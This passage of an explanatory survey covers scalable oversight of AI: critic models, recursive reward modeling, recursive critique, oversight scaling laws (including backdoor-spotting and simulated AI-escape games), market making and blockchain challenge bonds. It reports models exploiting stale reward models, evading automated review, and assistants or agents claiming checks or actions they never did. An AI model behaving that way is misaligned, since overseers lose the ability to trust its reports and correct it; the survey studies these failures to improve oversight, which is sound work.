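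The gain may have come more from GPT-5.4's ability than from its being a different model. On the 29 items with complete data, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better as a reviewer than Claude did on its own work.

The comparison may also be unfair to Claude. A program matched the reviews to the planted errors partly by searching for Korean keywords, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the main comparison were in English, so the program may have missed some errors that Claude found.

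Under every arrangement Song tested, at most 35 per cent of the reviewers' objections matched a planted error, though some of the others may have identified other real flaws. Using a different model also introduced a new kind of false alarm. Reviewers sometimes said that a tool or feature did not exist, possibly because it was missing from their training data.

Dong's results show that comparing reviewers by recall alone can be misleading. When Dong counted only objections serious enough to block a program, a stronger model from the same company as the programs' author had a recall 26.4 percentage points lower than the outside reviewer's, but it flagged only 3.3 per cent of correct programs, against the outside reviewer's 16 per cent. When Dong counted every comment, the stronger model had the higher recall, 59.1 per cent against 34.5, but also more false alarms. The two reviewers differed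 in which flaws they rated as serious as well as in which flaws they found.

An ordinary program can also catch errors that a model misses. In another of Dong's tests, a program traced every number in a scientific report to its source. It flagged all 49 reports that disagreed with their own results files or logs, but none of the 25 whose figures were wrong in the report, the results files and the logs. A reviewing model flagged 23 of those 25. The program suggested earlier for checking the bus report would also accept figures that matched an invented table.

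A program caught 92 of 140 faulty datasets and a model caught 65. Together they caught 112. The model also flagged 2.9 per cent of the clean datasets.

### Weak critics and stronger models

In most of these schemes, a person or model judges the critique. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a strong model instead revises its own answer after receiving a weaker model's critique. The critique may be only a note that a condition is missing or that a special case needs checking, so the weaker model can write it without having the correct answer. The strong model then has to work out whether the critique is useful.

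With one attempt per question, comments from a model with 3.8 billion parameters raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score from 61.6 to 72.1 per cent on a test of following precise instructions. On difficult science questions, its score rose only from 50.5 to 52 per cent. In a test with another pair of models, the stronger model solved 45 of 60 competition mathematics problems with comments and 43 without them.

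The strong model could revise its answer only when it had a comment, so some of the improvement may have come from the second try. Bad comments could also make its answers worse. Without comments, the strong model answered 74.8 per cent of the science questions correctly at least once in four attempts. This fell to 68.2 per cent when the researchers deliberately reused comments that had turned a right answer into a wrong one.

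Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to answer as if it had already received a useful comment. They kept a comment only if it was relevant and the revised answer was correct, and the model improved over successive rounds of training. Because this filter requires checking the revised answer, the method can help a model learn from a weak critic on questions that someone can mark. It doesn't show how to choose good comments when nobody knows the answer.

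### What silence from a critic is worth

If a critic raises no objection, the judge knows only that this critic, with this much effort, found nothing. The rates from Dong's first test show how little that can mean. If p is the chance that a program was correct before the review, the earlier formula for a passed check, adjusted for false alarms, gives a new chance of

p(1 − f) / (p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − r))

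If 90 per cent of programs are correct, the judge's confidence that a program is correct rises from 90 to 91.5 per cent when eight readings turn up no flaw, and to 91.7 per cent when twenty readings by three families of models turn up none.

Some errors survive because the critic has no clear standard to apply. Two models later judged that 44 of the 57 defective programs missed by all twenty of those readings failed on behaviour that the task description left open. Other errors may be hard to point to because they are spread over many lines, and a critic might have the same trouble with them as a debater has with an obfuscated argument. McAleese and colleagues tested mostly short programs and did not study such bugs.

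Marro and colleagues found direct evidence that critics had missed errors by comparing unrefuted answers to the same question. In 160 of 3,779 pairs, the two answers contradicted each other, so at least one had to be wrong. This happened in 14 to 18 per cent of pairs that included an answer from GPT-3.5, but in at most 0.4 per cent of pairs from the strongest models, though the comparison can't detect errors when both models give the same wrong answer.

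When a more capable critic finds no flaw, that can be much stronger evidence that there is none. Shao and colleagues checked their best competition proofs 64 times each, and the proofs that human experts accepted as complete had passed every check.

Judges may also become less careful when they have a critic. In the two pairs of models for which Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from debate, the share of verdicts for which judges did any checking fell by tens of percentage points when a critic took part. Trębacz warns that developers may rely too much on automated review and that models may learn to evade its checks.

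To estimate how much weight to give a critic's failure to find a flaw, an overseer can plant errors and count how many the critic misses. The estimate is only reliable if the planted errors resemble real ones. The bugs that McAleese's contractors inserted were, on average, more serious and harder for people to spot than those already caught in code written by ChatGPT, and nobody can count the real bugs that every reviewer missed.

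## Recursive reward modeling: trained assistants for each evaluation

People can train a critic only if they can tell its good criticisms from its bad ones, which gets harder as the work being criticized becomes longer or more technical. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed dividing the job of evaluating such work among assistants with narrower jobs that people can judge.

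The proposal builds on reward modeling, an existing way to train a model on tasks that have no automatic score:

1. People judge samples of the model's work, for example by choosing the better of two answers.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments.
3. The first model practises the task while the reward model scores every attempt, so people have to judge only a small share of them.

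In recursive reward modeling, people first use reward modeling to train assistants on tasks simple enough to judge without help. They then evaluate a more capable model with the assistants' help and use these evaluations to train its reward model. They can repeat the procedure with harder tasks each time. To train a model to write fantasy novels, for instance, people could use assistants that summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop, all of which are much easier than writing a novel.

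### The assumption that evaluating is easier than doing

Leike and colleagues assume that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. Evaluation here includes both finding a flaw and judging it. The assumption doesn't cover the effort of making a claim, because it compares evaluation with doing the job properly. A consultancy might take six months to write an accurate bus report that a reader could check in 50 hours, as the assumption predicts, but the false sentence on page 140 took only a minute to write.

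The effort of showing someone a flaw is missing too. An assistant has to explain a report's flaws to the person it is helping, which someone evaluating the report alone doesn't have to do.

Leike and colleagues accept that the assumption fails for some tasks, such as yes-or-no questions, which anyone can answer by guessing. They expect it to hold again if the user also asks for an explanation, since checking an explanation is usually easier than producing one. Obfuscated arguments are an exception.

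People may also overestimate how well they have evaluated something. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people worked with code containing defects that had passed the automated checks. The share who caught the defect ranged from 8 to 75 per cent across six tasks, but average confidence stayed between 3.8 and 4.5 out of 5.

### Three assistants for one report

Suppose the city office trains three assistants to help its staff evaluate the bus report:

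- The sources assistant opens every document the report cites and compares the figures. It finds the 40 per cent that should be 4.
- The calculations assistant recomputes the totals and percentages from the report's own numbers.
- The omissions assistant looks for events that could have changed ridership but don't appear in the report. In the version with accurate figures, it finds the strike.

Staff can train the sources assistant without help, because comparing a sentence with a row of a table takes two minutes. The omissions assistant is harder to train, because staff would need to know what the report left out to tell whether the assistant's list is complete. So they might train more assistants to search local news from the months around the fare cut, or to estimate how much past strikes reduced ridership.

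If every evaluation calls on k assistants, each of which needs k more, and so on to depth d, one report requires

1 + k + k² + … + k^d = (k^(d+1) − 1) / (k − 1)

evaluations. With three assistants at each point and a depth of four, that is 121. With ten, it is 11,111.

Training removes most of these calls. Once the office has used the lower levels to train the top three assistants, those three can work alone, and a new report takes 1 + k evaluations, or four. If each of the four levels has three kinds of assistant, the office must train 12. If each assistant needs 1,000 human judgments at ten minutes each, the training takes 2,000 hours, as long as checking 40 reports by hand. That adds 20 hours per report if the office evaluates 100 reports, and 12 minutes per report if it evaluates 10,000.

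The developer therefore spends most of the effort of finding flaws in advance, and the amount saved depends on how long the assistants stay reliable. Leike and colleagues note that models learn to exploit a reward model that developers have stopped updating, so people must keep supplying judgments during training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automated verifiers, likewise found that a verifier's errors change as the model in training improves, so its accuracy before training is a poor guide to how reliable it will remain.

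### Summaries of whole books

At OpenAI, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) tried an early form of the scheme in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. They trained GPT-3 to summarise books, mostly fiction, that averaged more than 100,000 words. A program cut each book into about 200 sections. The model summarised each section, then combined the summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and repeated this until it had one summary of the whole book, usually after three rounds.

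Hired workers wrote sample summaries and chose the better of two summaries written by the model. Above the lowest level, they judged each summary only against the shorter summaries it combined, without reading the book. Reading a whole book took them more than 12 hours on average, and summarising it took another hour. Together, reading and summarising took over 50 times as long as one of the smaller tasks.

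For the final test, two workers read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated summaries of it from 1 to 7. Over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored 6, and over 15 per cent scored 5. Some human summaries received the same scores but were much better on average. The model's summaries often read like lists of events.

Whole-book summaries also scored lower than summaries at any single level, because they contained errors from every level. In *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, someone asks for the main character's hand, meaning a dance. The model saw only a short passage and wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage". A worker at the next level who saw only that summary could not have known it was wrong. Wu and colleagues also worried that summaries could miss themes that build up through small details, such as growing resentment, because each detail may be too minor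 to include in a chapter summary.

Training on the higher levels brought no improvement. A model trained on only the first branch of the tree did about as well as one trained on all of it, and the last model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before. Wu and colleagues could not fully explain this, but they found that workers agreed less often when the summaries from below were less coherent, so errors at lower levels made judging harder at higher ones. Letting workers consult the original text might have helped, but GPT-3 could take in only about 1,500 words at a time.

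The experiment saved human time in training, but each new book still required a tree of more than 220 summaries because Wu and colleagues did not train a model to summarise a book in one step.

### Judging a critique of a critique

A person who can't evaluate a piece of work directly may still be able to evaluate someone else's criticism of it. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether each further level of criticism makes evaluation easier. They gave 32 graduates multiple-choice questions from Chinese examinations. Some people answered alone. Others read two answers, criticised them and then gave their own answer. Others also read two of those critiques, criticised them and then answered.

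In mathematics, accuracy rose from 66 per cent for people answering alone to 83 per cent for critiques and 91 per cent for critiques of critiques. A further level of critique, tested in two subjects, raised it to 94 per cent. People spent about 15 minutes per question at every level. In Chinese reading, the time fell from 18 minutes for an answer to 10 minutes for a critique of critiques.

Part of the improvement came from using more people. A critique of critiques uses the work of five people, so Wen and colleagues compared it with a vote among critiques that took the same total effort. In mathematics, the vote was right 87 per cent of the time, four points less than the critique of critiques. In the other four subjects, the critique of critiques scored 0 to 2.6 points higher than the vote. Each subject had only 64 questions, so one question was worth 1.6 points.

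Wen and colleagues then asked people to judge the work of two Qwen models on tests where the models outscored them. The table shows the percentage of questions people answered correctly.

| Test and model size | Answering alone | Judging the model's answers | Judging its critiques | Judging its critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7 billion parameters | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
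| Mathematics, 72 billion parameters | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| English, 7 billion parameters | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| English, 72 billion parameters | 34.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

Most of the benefit came from seeing the model's answers, and the last level lowered accuracy in three of the four cases. Wen and colleagues also left out questions that a model got wrong every time. An overseer most needs help with those questions, because every critique may repeat the same mistake.

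When models did all the judging, they usually failed to recover from a shared mistake. Given two wrong answers, Gemma 2 9B reached the right answer 13.6 per cent of the time and Qwen2.5 14B 1.1 per cent. Both are small models from 2024 that nobody had trained for this job. Shao and colleagues trained a model to check critiques of proofs, and it was far more useful.

### How many levels help

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) calculated when adding levels is worthwhile. They imagined a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. They measured ability with Elo, the chess rating system, in which a player rated 400 points below an opponent is expected to win about one game in eleven.

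Smaller steps make each contest easier for the overseer, but every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Suppose the final model is 800 points stronger than the first overseer, and the rules give an overseer a 400-point advantage over an opponent of equal ability. If ability helps both sides equally, the formula in the paper gives these results:

| Steps | Chance of success at each step | Chance that every step succeeds |
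|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 10 | 86% | 23% |

The scheme succeeds more often with four steps than with one or ten, but it still fails two times in three. Without the 400-point advantage, one step would be best and would succeed about 1 per cent of the time.

Engels and colleagues estimated the real advantages by having language models play four games. With a 400-point gap and the best number of steps, oversight succeeded 51.7 per cent of the time in debate and 13.5 per cent in Mafia, a party game about finding a hidden traitor. It succeeded 10 per cent of the time when the overseer had to spot a backdoor in a program, and 9.4 per cent in a simulated escape from an AI company. The debate result is close to chance, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time.

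As the gap grew, the best number of steps increased in every game except the backdoor game. In that game, two steps were best for a middle range of gaps and one step was best for larger gaps, because ability helped the attacker more than the overseer. In all four games, success generally became less likely as the gap grew.

These figures come from simple games between older models, and the experiments tested only single steps. The calculation assumes that success at one step doesn't affect the next, but Engels and colleagues warn that real steps may depend on each other, which could make errors larger or smaller.

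### Whether errors grow or fade

Leike and colleagues left open whether an assistant's mistakes would lead to bigger ones in the next model. A simple calculation shows what this depends on. Let a be the chance that an evaluator makes a new mistake, e the chance that an assistant's report is wrong, and c the chance that a wrong report misleads the evaluator. With k assistants and small error rates, the chance of a wrong evaluation is roughly

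a + cke

Suppose each evaluator has three assistants (k = 3) and a is 2 per cent at every level. If evaluators catch 80 per cent of wrong reports, c is 0.2 and the error rate stays below 5 per cent however many levels there are. If they catch only half, c is 0.5 and the error rate reaches 26 per cent after four levels. Errors keep growing when ck is more than 1, so an evaluator with more assistants has to catch a larger share of their mistakes to prevent this.

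*OrchestraBench* (2026) measured how far faults spread through chains of AI agents and found that hidden errors spread most easily. For errors of meaning that caused no visible failure, its measure of spread rose from 0.93 in three-step chains to 4.67 in seven-step chains. Failures in the agents' tools did not spread at all.

Dividing a job more finely can also move errors to the step that combines the parts. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) compared five ways to divide a tax calculation among AI agents. The two with the broadest roles produced 49 and 56 wrong results, and two intermediate ones produced 34 each. The finest division produced 46, of which 39 began at the final step, which combined the other agents' work.

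Decomposition can instead make failures visible. *SheetMind* (2025) tested AI agents on spreadsheet tasks. Adding a manager that split each task into parts reduced the share of files that looked plausible but were wrong from 35 to 24 per cent. Some tasks that would have produced a wrong file now stopped partway, which a user can see.

In training, the pattern of errors matters more than the error rate alone. *Checking the Checkers* concludes that random errors mostly slow learning, but that wrongly accepted answers can make progress stall or collapse if the model learns to produce more of them.

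### Flaws that no assistant reports

An assistant in recursive reward modeling is rewarded when the person using it rates its help highly. Unlike a debater, it has no opponent whose errors it can expose. If the sources assistant says that all 300 figures match their sources, staff who don't trace the figures themselves may reward it even if it never opened a document.

Consulting several assistants helps less if they miss the same things. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. By the standard formula, 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), the ten provide as much information as about 3.5 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that its panel was equivalent to even fewer independent judges, and that the panel's majority vote was less accurate than its best member. According to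 *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable, so better assistants may share more of the claimant's blind spots.

A flaw can also fall outside every assistant's job. Leike and colleagues say the list of jobs must be exhaustive, because a model may behave arbitrarily badly on anything that nobody evaluates. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes such a case in a working customer-service system. The AI judge detected most of a group of serious defects, such as losing track of earlier parts of a conversation, but its scoring sheet had no category for them. It filed 113 of 114 under "brand voice", and the system never passed them to staff.

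People may stop looking for errors once a model has divided up the work. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions related to AI safety. In one arrangement, a Gemini model split each question into parts, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to a person. The accuracy of three-person panels rose from 62.5 to 64.5 per cent overall. But on questions that Gemini got wrong on its own, their accuracy fell from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent, which an overseer who tracked only overall accuracy would have missed. On one set of questions, the model filled in 96 per cent of the parts, so people mostly reviewed its answers. The study did not establish that the assistance caused these changes in accuracy.

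### Adding critics and planting errors

Leike and colleagues suggested training one assistant to propose how to divide an evaluation and another to point out what the division leaves out. For the bus report, the second assistant might object that nobody has looked for other reasons why ridership rose. Staff would then have to judge its objections. Leike and colleagues also suggested using several assistants for the same job.

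An assistant can also examine one part of a text while still seeing the rest. The error-finding model in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) reads a full solution, then repeatedly splits it in two and searches each piece, with the complete text available every time. A model that read *Pride and Prejudice* this way would have had the context to recognise the invitation to dance.

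Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found that people checking facts relied too much on an AI assistant when it displayed its verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing only search results and evidence led them to trust it more appropriately. The sources assistant would therefore do better to show the sentence beside the table row than to mark the figure as checked.

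Planted errors can catch an assistant that claims to have checked everything but hasn't. The city office could change ten figures in an accurate report and reward the sources assistant only for finding them. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) tests verifiers on matched pairs of records of AI agents' work. In one record, the agent claims to have done something it never did, and in the other it makes a claim that the record supports. The test also counts false alarms, so a verifier gets no credit for objecting to both.

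Practice on planted errors may not carry over to natural ones. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) trained three small models on multiplication and Sudoku solutions, a fifth of which contained planted errors followed by corrections. The models did not learn to correct themselves. Checking another model's work is a different task, though, and larger models might learn more. Planting errors is also hardest where the office most needs it, because to test the omissions assistant, staff must first think of something important that a report could leave out.

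## Markets, bonds and bounties: charging for false claims

An assistant that overlooks a flaw loses nothing if the person it is helping overlooks it too. Market-style schemes reward finding the flaw. Some reward a model for changing a forecast of what the judge will believe, and others give a successful challenger money from the claimant's bond.

### Predicting what a person will finally believe

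In 2020 Evan Hubinger proposed *AI safety via market making*, which trains two models on yes-or-no questions. A predictor forecasts what a person will believe, and a trader writes arguments that change the forecast.

1. The predictor gives the probability that it expects the person to assign to "yes" at the end.
2. The trader writes an argument meant to move that number as far as possible, in either direction.
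3. The predictor reads the argument and gives a new number.
4. They continue until the number stops changing.
5. The person reads the arguments and gives a final probability.

Training rewards the predictor for coming close to the person's final probability, and the trader for each movement it causes. Developers then keep the predictor and discard the trader.

Suppose the question is whether bus ridership rose 40 per cent, and the predictor starts by giving this a 70 per cent probability. The trader quotes the row of the table that shows a rise of 4 per cent. The predictor lowers its probability to 5 per cent, and the trader earns 65 points, the size of the drop.

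Hubinger's model is a prediction market, where people buy "yes" contracts, which pay $1 if a statement turns out to be true, or "no" contracts, which pay $1 if it turns out to be false. When "yes" costs 70 cents, "no" costs 30. A trader with an argument that will bring the final belief down to 5 per cent can buy "no" for 30 cents and expect it to be worth 95. If the price doesn't change, nobody has such an argument. Hubinger therefore treats a stable prediction as an estimate of what the person would think after hearing every argument on both sides.

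A false claim can earn a reward early in training. The trader might invent a passenger count that pushes the prediction from 70 to 90, then earn more in the next round by exposing the lie. But the predictor's reward depends on the person's final view, so it learns to ignore claims that a later argument will refute. Once it does, false claims earn nothing, however many the trader makes. To help expose lies, the trader can also cross-examine a saved copy of itself.

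The trader must optimize only for its next reward, because one that planned ahead could push the prediction up to 90 and then down to 5, collecting 105 points instead of 65. Paul Christiano had found a similar problem in Katja Grace's older idea of rewarding a liar whenever its information changes your mind. The liar would release the truth in tiny pieces and collect a reward for each. Hubinger wants the predictor to help check that neither model plans beyond its current step. He thinks this would be easier than checking that a debater doesn't plan beyond its current debate.

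One commenter on *AI safety via market making* objected that market making could settle fewer questions than debate. Suppose a person needs the sum of 1,024 numbers but can add only two at a time. In a debate over a wrong total, splitting the sum in half ten times leads to a false addition that the person can check. In market making, the person has to reach the right total from the arguments alone, which takes 1,023 additions. In the terms used earlier, market making can handle the equivalent of NP and debate the equivalent of PSPACE.

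Hubinger replied that the trader could quote the predictor's own sums for the two halves, so the person would only have to add those. If the predictor is right about smaller sums, one argument is enough to expose a wrong total. But the person then relies on answers that nobody has checked, and these can support each other in a circle. The predictor's answer that 8 − 5 = 2 might rest on its answer that 2 + 5 = 8, and vice versa. The person could insist that every argument rest on simpler questions, though outside arithmetic it is often unclear which question is simpler.

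Experiments so far have tested the exchange of arguments without the training. Holmes (2024) built a toy version in *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*. In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) had the same model play both roles for up to ten rounds and compared its last answer with its first. On questions about common misconceptions, accuracy rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points for GPT models, 5.0 for Llama models and 6.1 for Qwen models. Results varied widely, with one mid-sized Qwen model gaining 11 to 18 points on all five tests and two open GPT models each doing worse on four of the five.

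Some of the improvement may have come just from looking at the question again. Gho and colleagues also assumed that the trader argued in good faith, so they did not test whether the scheme discourages lying.

### When a challenge pays

Under a bond-and-challenge system, a claim stands unless someone disputes it before a deadline. The claimant puts up a bond, and so does anyone who disputes the claim. The judge looks only at disputed claims, and some or all of the loser's bond goes to the winner.

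Let p be the chance that the challenger wins, R the reward for winning, B the challenger's bond and c the cost of making the challenge. On average the challenger ends up with pR − (1 − p)B − c, so a challenge pays if

pR > c + (1 − p)B

Suppose a checker's time costs $60 an hour, and R and B are both $200. Tracing the bus report's figure of 40 per cent takes ten minutes, so c is $10. With the table as evidence, the challenger is almost certain to win and gains about $190. In the version where a strike distorts an accurate figure, the judge could decide either way. If p is 0.5, the challenger would lose $10 on average and would do better to stay silent. Nobody would pay $20,000 for a new survey to dispute the figure from private data either.

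The $10 is enough only for a challenger who knows which figure to trace. Someone who has to search the whole report will spend about 25 hours, or $1,500, to find the wrong figure, and a $200 reward covers only a small part of that.

A similar calculation applies to the claimant. Let d be the chance that someone exposes a false claim, S the claimant's bond and G the gain if the claim escapes. Lying loses money on average if

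dS > (1 − d)G

If the false figure is worth $10,000 to the consultancy and checkers trace a random 30 of the 300 figures, d is 0.1 and the bond must exceed $90,000. If they trace 270, a bond of just over $1,100 is enough, but if they trace none, no bond is large enough.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Blockchains provide working examples of these systems. A blockchain such as Ethereum is a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly, and because they all repeat every calculation, long calculations are very expensive. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, designed a system called Truebit that moves the calculation elsewhere and uses Ethereum only as a referee:

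1. A solver posts an answer, backed by a deposit.
2. A challenger who disagrees also puts up a deposit.
3. The solver publishes short fingerprints of its computer's complete state at equally spaced points in the calculation.
4. The challenger names the first fingerprint that differs from its own.
5. They repeat this for the interval before that point, until a single step remains.
6. Ethereum's computers carry out that step and declare a winner.

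With ten fingerprints in each round, a dispute over a billion steps takes nine rounds. This resembles the debate over Alice's count of the primes, but Truebit's challenger never faces an obfuscated argument, because anyone who reruns the calculation has a complete, correct record and can see where the solver's record differs. Finding the error therefore takes about as much work as producing the answer, while showing and judging it take very little.

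*opML* (2024) applies this procedure to the outputs of AI models, and *TAO* (2025) adapts it to the rounding errors in neural networks' arithmetic. Both can establish that a particular model produced a particular output. But a model can produce a false sentence about bus ridership without making any arithmetic errors, and the referee would then uphold that sentence.

### Many false claims at once

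Arbitrum is a network that processes transactions outside Ethereum and posts the results there about once an hour. Anyone then has about seven days to dispute them. An attacker who got a false result accepted could steal the funds held in the network.

An attacker can also post many false claims to exhaust the defenders or delay everyone. In Arbitrum's original system, N accomplices could delay a decision by roughly 2N challenge periods by losing their disputes to each other as slowly as possible. A challenge period lasts about a week, so ten accomplices could delay a decision by about 20 weeks. Arbitrum therefore restricted participation to an approved list.

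*BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) presents the replacement. Each claim commits its author to the entire history of the calculation, so all honest parties can defend the same claim without having to trust each other. A dispute ends within two challenge periods, however many false claims there are. But the defenders have to answer every false claim, so their costs can rise in proportion to the attacker's. Alvarez and colleagues say that realistic settings can make the attacker spend ten times as much as the defenders.

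Arbitrum proposes a ratio of 6.46 to 1 for its main network. At that ratio, defenders facing an attacker prepared to lose $1 billion need about $155 million. They must have the money at the start but recover it if they win. A higher ratio would make attacks less attractive, but it would also require larger bonds from honest parties. At a ratio of 1,000 to 1, opening a challenge would require a bond of a million ether, Ethereum's currency, worth about $2.56 billion in October 2024.

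In *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments*, Nehab and Teixeira (2022) reduce the defenders' work by making the false claims compete in a knockout tournament. Each round eliminates half the claims, so the honest side plays ten matches against 1,023 false claims. The disadvantage is delay. Alvarez and colleagues, who designed the competing system BoLD, calculate that eight false claims could hold up a tournament for five weeks, compared with two weeks for BoLD. Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira (2024), in *Dave*, later shortened the tournament to between two and five challenge periods.

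A designer can also choose the size of the bond to limit what a flood of claims costs the defenders. Suppose an attacker has T to spend, every claim needs a bond of B, and answering a false claim costs P. The attacker can make T/B claims, so the defenders need up to

PT/B + B

including their own bond. This is smallest when B = √(PT), and the total is then 2√(PT). Shoup, in *Fraud Proof Protocols*, works this out for a simpler version of BoLD that relies on cryptographic proofs. If P is 1.3 ether and the attacker has 3 million, a bond of about 2,000 lets the defenders win with about 4,000.

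Shoup, one of BoLD's designers, also found a much cheaper defence. In 2025, producing a cryptographic proof of a whole hour's results cost less than one ether. If the defenders produce that proof once there are about ten false claims, they never need more than about 1.8 ether. This is the approach that works for formal proofs, except that the claimant writes out the checkable version only if someone disputes the claim.

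Bonds also have to cover the harm from delay. With the 3-ether bond suggested for Dave, an attacker could delay withdrawals by 1.75 days. Shoup estimates this would cost Arbitrum's users about 200 ether if they all wanted to withdraw at once, but only 1.4 ether on an average day.

### Why nobody checks when nearly every claim is true

Bonds can deter nearly all false claims, but then checkers have almost nothing to find. If they stop checking, lying becomes safe again. This is called the verifier's dilemma.

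Mamageishvili and Felten (2023), in *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, analyse it as a game between one claimant and one checker. Let x be the share of claims that are false. Checking costs c and catching a false claim pays R, so a check earns xR − c on average. If x is above c/R, it pays to check every claim, and the claimant does better to stop lying. If x is below c/R, it doesn't pay to check at all, and the claimant does better to lie. The only balance is at

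x = c/R

If a check costs c = $10 and the reward for catching a false claim is R = $200, 5 per cent of claims are false. If the checker also loses L whenever a false claim escapes, the share of false claims falls to c/(R + L).

The claimant's payoffs determine how often the checker examines claims. If the claimant forfeits R when caught lying and gains U when a lie goes undetected, lying breaks even when the checker examines a share U/(R + U) of the claims. The table shows the results when a check costs $10 and a successful lie is worth $600.

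| Reward, paid from the claimant's bond | False claims | Claims checked | False claims that escape, as a share of all claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 5% | 75% | 1.25% |
| $400 | 2.5% | 60% | 1% |
| $1,000 | 1% | 37.5% | 0.63% |

A fivefold increase in the reward cuts lies by four-fifths but only halves those that go undetected, because the checker inspects claims less often. Adding checkers doesn't help, because they share the reward and each has less reason to check. With the values that Mamageishvili and Felten consider realistic for a blockchain, going from one checker to twelve raises the rate of false claims from about 0.9 to 3.4 per million. They expect real systems to do better than the model, because some people check claims for the public good or to protect their reputations. Landis (2023), in *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups*, used a more detailed model and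 also found the dilemma serious.

Paying people for each check doesn't ensure that they check, because they can collect the money without looking. Truebit, a system designed by Teutsch and Reitwießner, instead makes sure that there are errors to find. It secretly orders solvers to submit a wrong answer about once in every thousand tasks, and pays a jackpot to anyone who catches it. If a check costs $10, the jackpot has to be at least $10,000 to cover that cost on average. Users pay for this through a charge that Teutsch and Reitwießner put at 500 to 5,000 per cent of the cost of the calculation. Deposits also have to exceed the expected jackpot, or someone could submit a wrong answer and collect the prize for reporting it.

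Another remedy is the attention challenge. A checker is randomly required to report the result of the calculation or pay a penalty. Only someone who has done the calculation can tell whether a report is due, so an idle checker risks the penalty every time. Checking is worthwhile if the chance of having to report, multiplied by the penalty, is greater than the cost of a check. *opML* puts the extra cost at $0.002 for a request that costs $0.001 to compute. The method works only if every careful checker will get exactly the same result. Two people who read the bus report carefully would write different reviews, and neither could prove to a program that they had read it.

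### Charging for every claim, and paying for refutations

An honest claimant gets the bond back, so bonds do little to discourage someone who submits a thousand correct papers. A nonrefundable fee would discourage them more. In 1992 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed a similar deterrent for email, using computing time instead of money. The sender's computer would have to solve a moderately hard puzzle tied to each message before sending it, and the recipient could check the solution almost instantly. If a puzzle took ten seconds, one computer could send at most 8,640 messages a day. An ordinary user would hardly notice, but someone sending millions a day would need hundreds of machines.

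A fee can also pay for checking. If the consultancy had to pay $10 for each of its 300 statistics, the $3,000 would cover the 50 hours needed to trace them all. If it padded the report with more figures, the extra fees would cover checking those too. But careful and careless authors would pay the same fee, and some would leave out a true and useful figure that wasn't worth $10 to them. If authors had to use computing time instead of paying money, the burden would also be much lighter for a company with its own data centre than for a private citizen.

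With a bounty, a third party pays for refutations and nobody has to post a bond. This suits a funder who wants to test claims that other people have already published. The weakness lies in how little a bad challenge costs. The condition for a challenge to pay can be rewritten as

p > (c + B) / (R + B)

Suppose a model can write an objection for $1 and a successful objection earns $200. With no bond, the objection breaks even at a 1 in 200 chance of success. The curl project's bug bounty was in a similar position. With a $200 bond, the objection needs a slightly better than even chance. The bond also deters a careful reader who thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a claim is wrong, even if the judge would want to hear the objection.

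### Claims that no program can settle

Ethereum can settle a dispute about one step of a calculation. But people or models have to judge most of the claims an overseer cares about, and how well bonds work in those cases depends on how good the verdicts are.

In *A New Incentive Model For Content Trust* (2025), a publisher puts up a bond behind an article, a challenger must match it, and a jury whose members also put up bonds decides. *Accord* (2026) describes a similar jury for disputes such as whether a freelancer delivered a $2,000 piece of work. In its example, a juror whose vote matches the final ruling earns $7 and a share of what the other jurors forfeit. At $60 an hour, $7 pays for seven minutes, which is enough to compare a sentence with a table but not to decide whether a strike makes a figure misleading. Because jurors earn money by agreeing with the ruling, they also have a reason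 to guess what the others will think instead of studying the case. *Accord* accepts that an attacker can buy a verdict, and advises using the system only when the dispute is worth less than the bribe would cost.

Judges also make honest mistakes, and these limit how large a bond can be. Let e be the chance that a true claim loses, and V what the claim is worth to its author. Leaving aside anything the author might win from failed challengers, an honest author will make the claim only if (1 − e)V > eS. To deter lies without deterring honest authors, the bond must therefore satisfy

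(1 − d)G/d < S < (1 − e)V/e

If true and false claims are worth the same to their authors, a bond can deter false claims without deterring true ones only if false claims lose more often than true ones (d is greater than e). If the flags from Dong's reviewing model decided the outcome, d would be 0.3 and e would be 0.16, so the bond would have to be between 2.3 and 5.25 times the value of the claim. With obfuscated arguments, d and e are almost equal, so hardly any bond could deter only the false claims.

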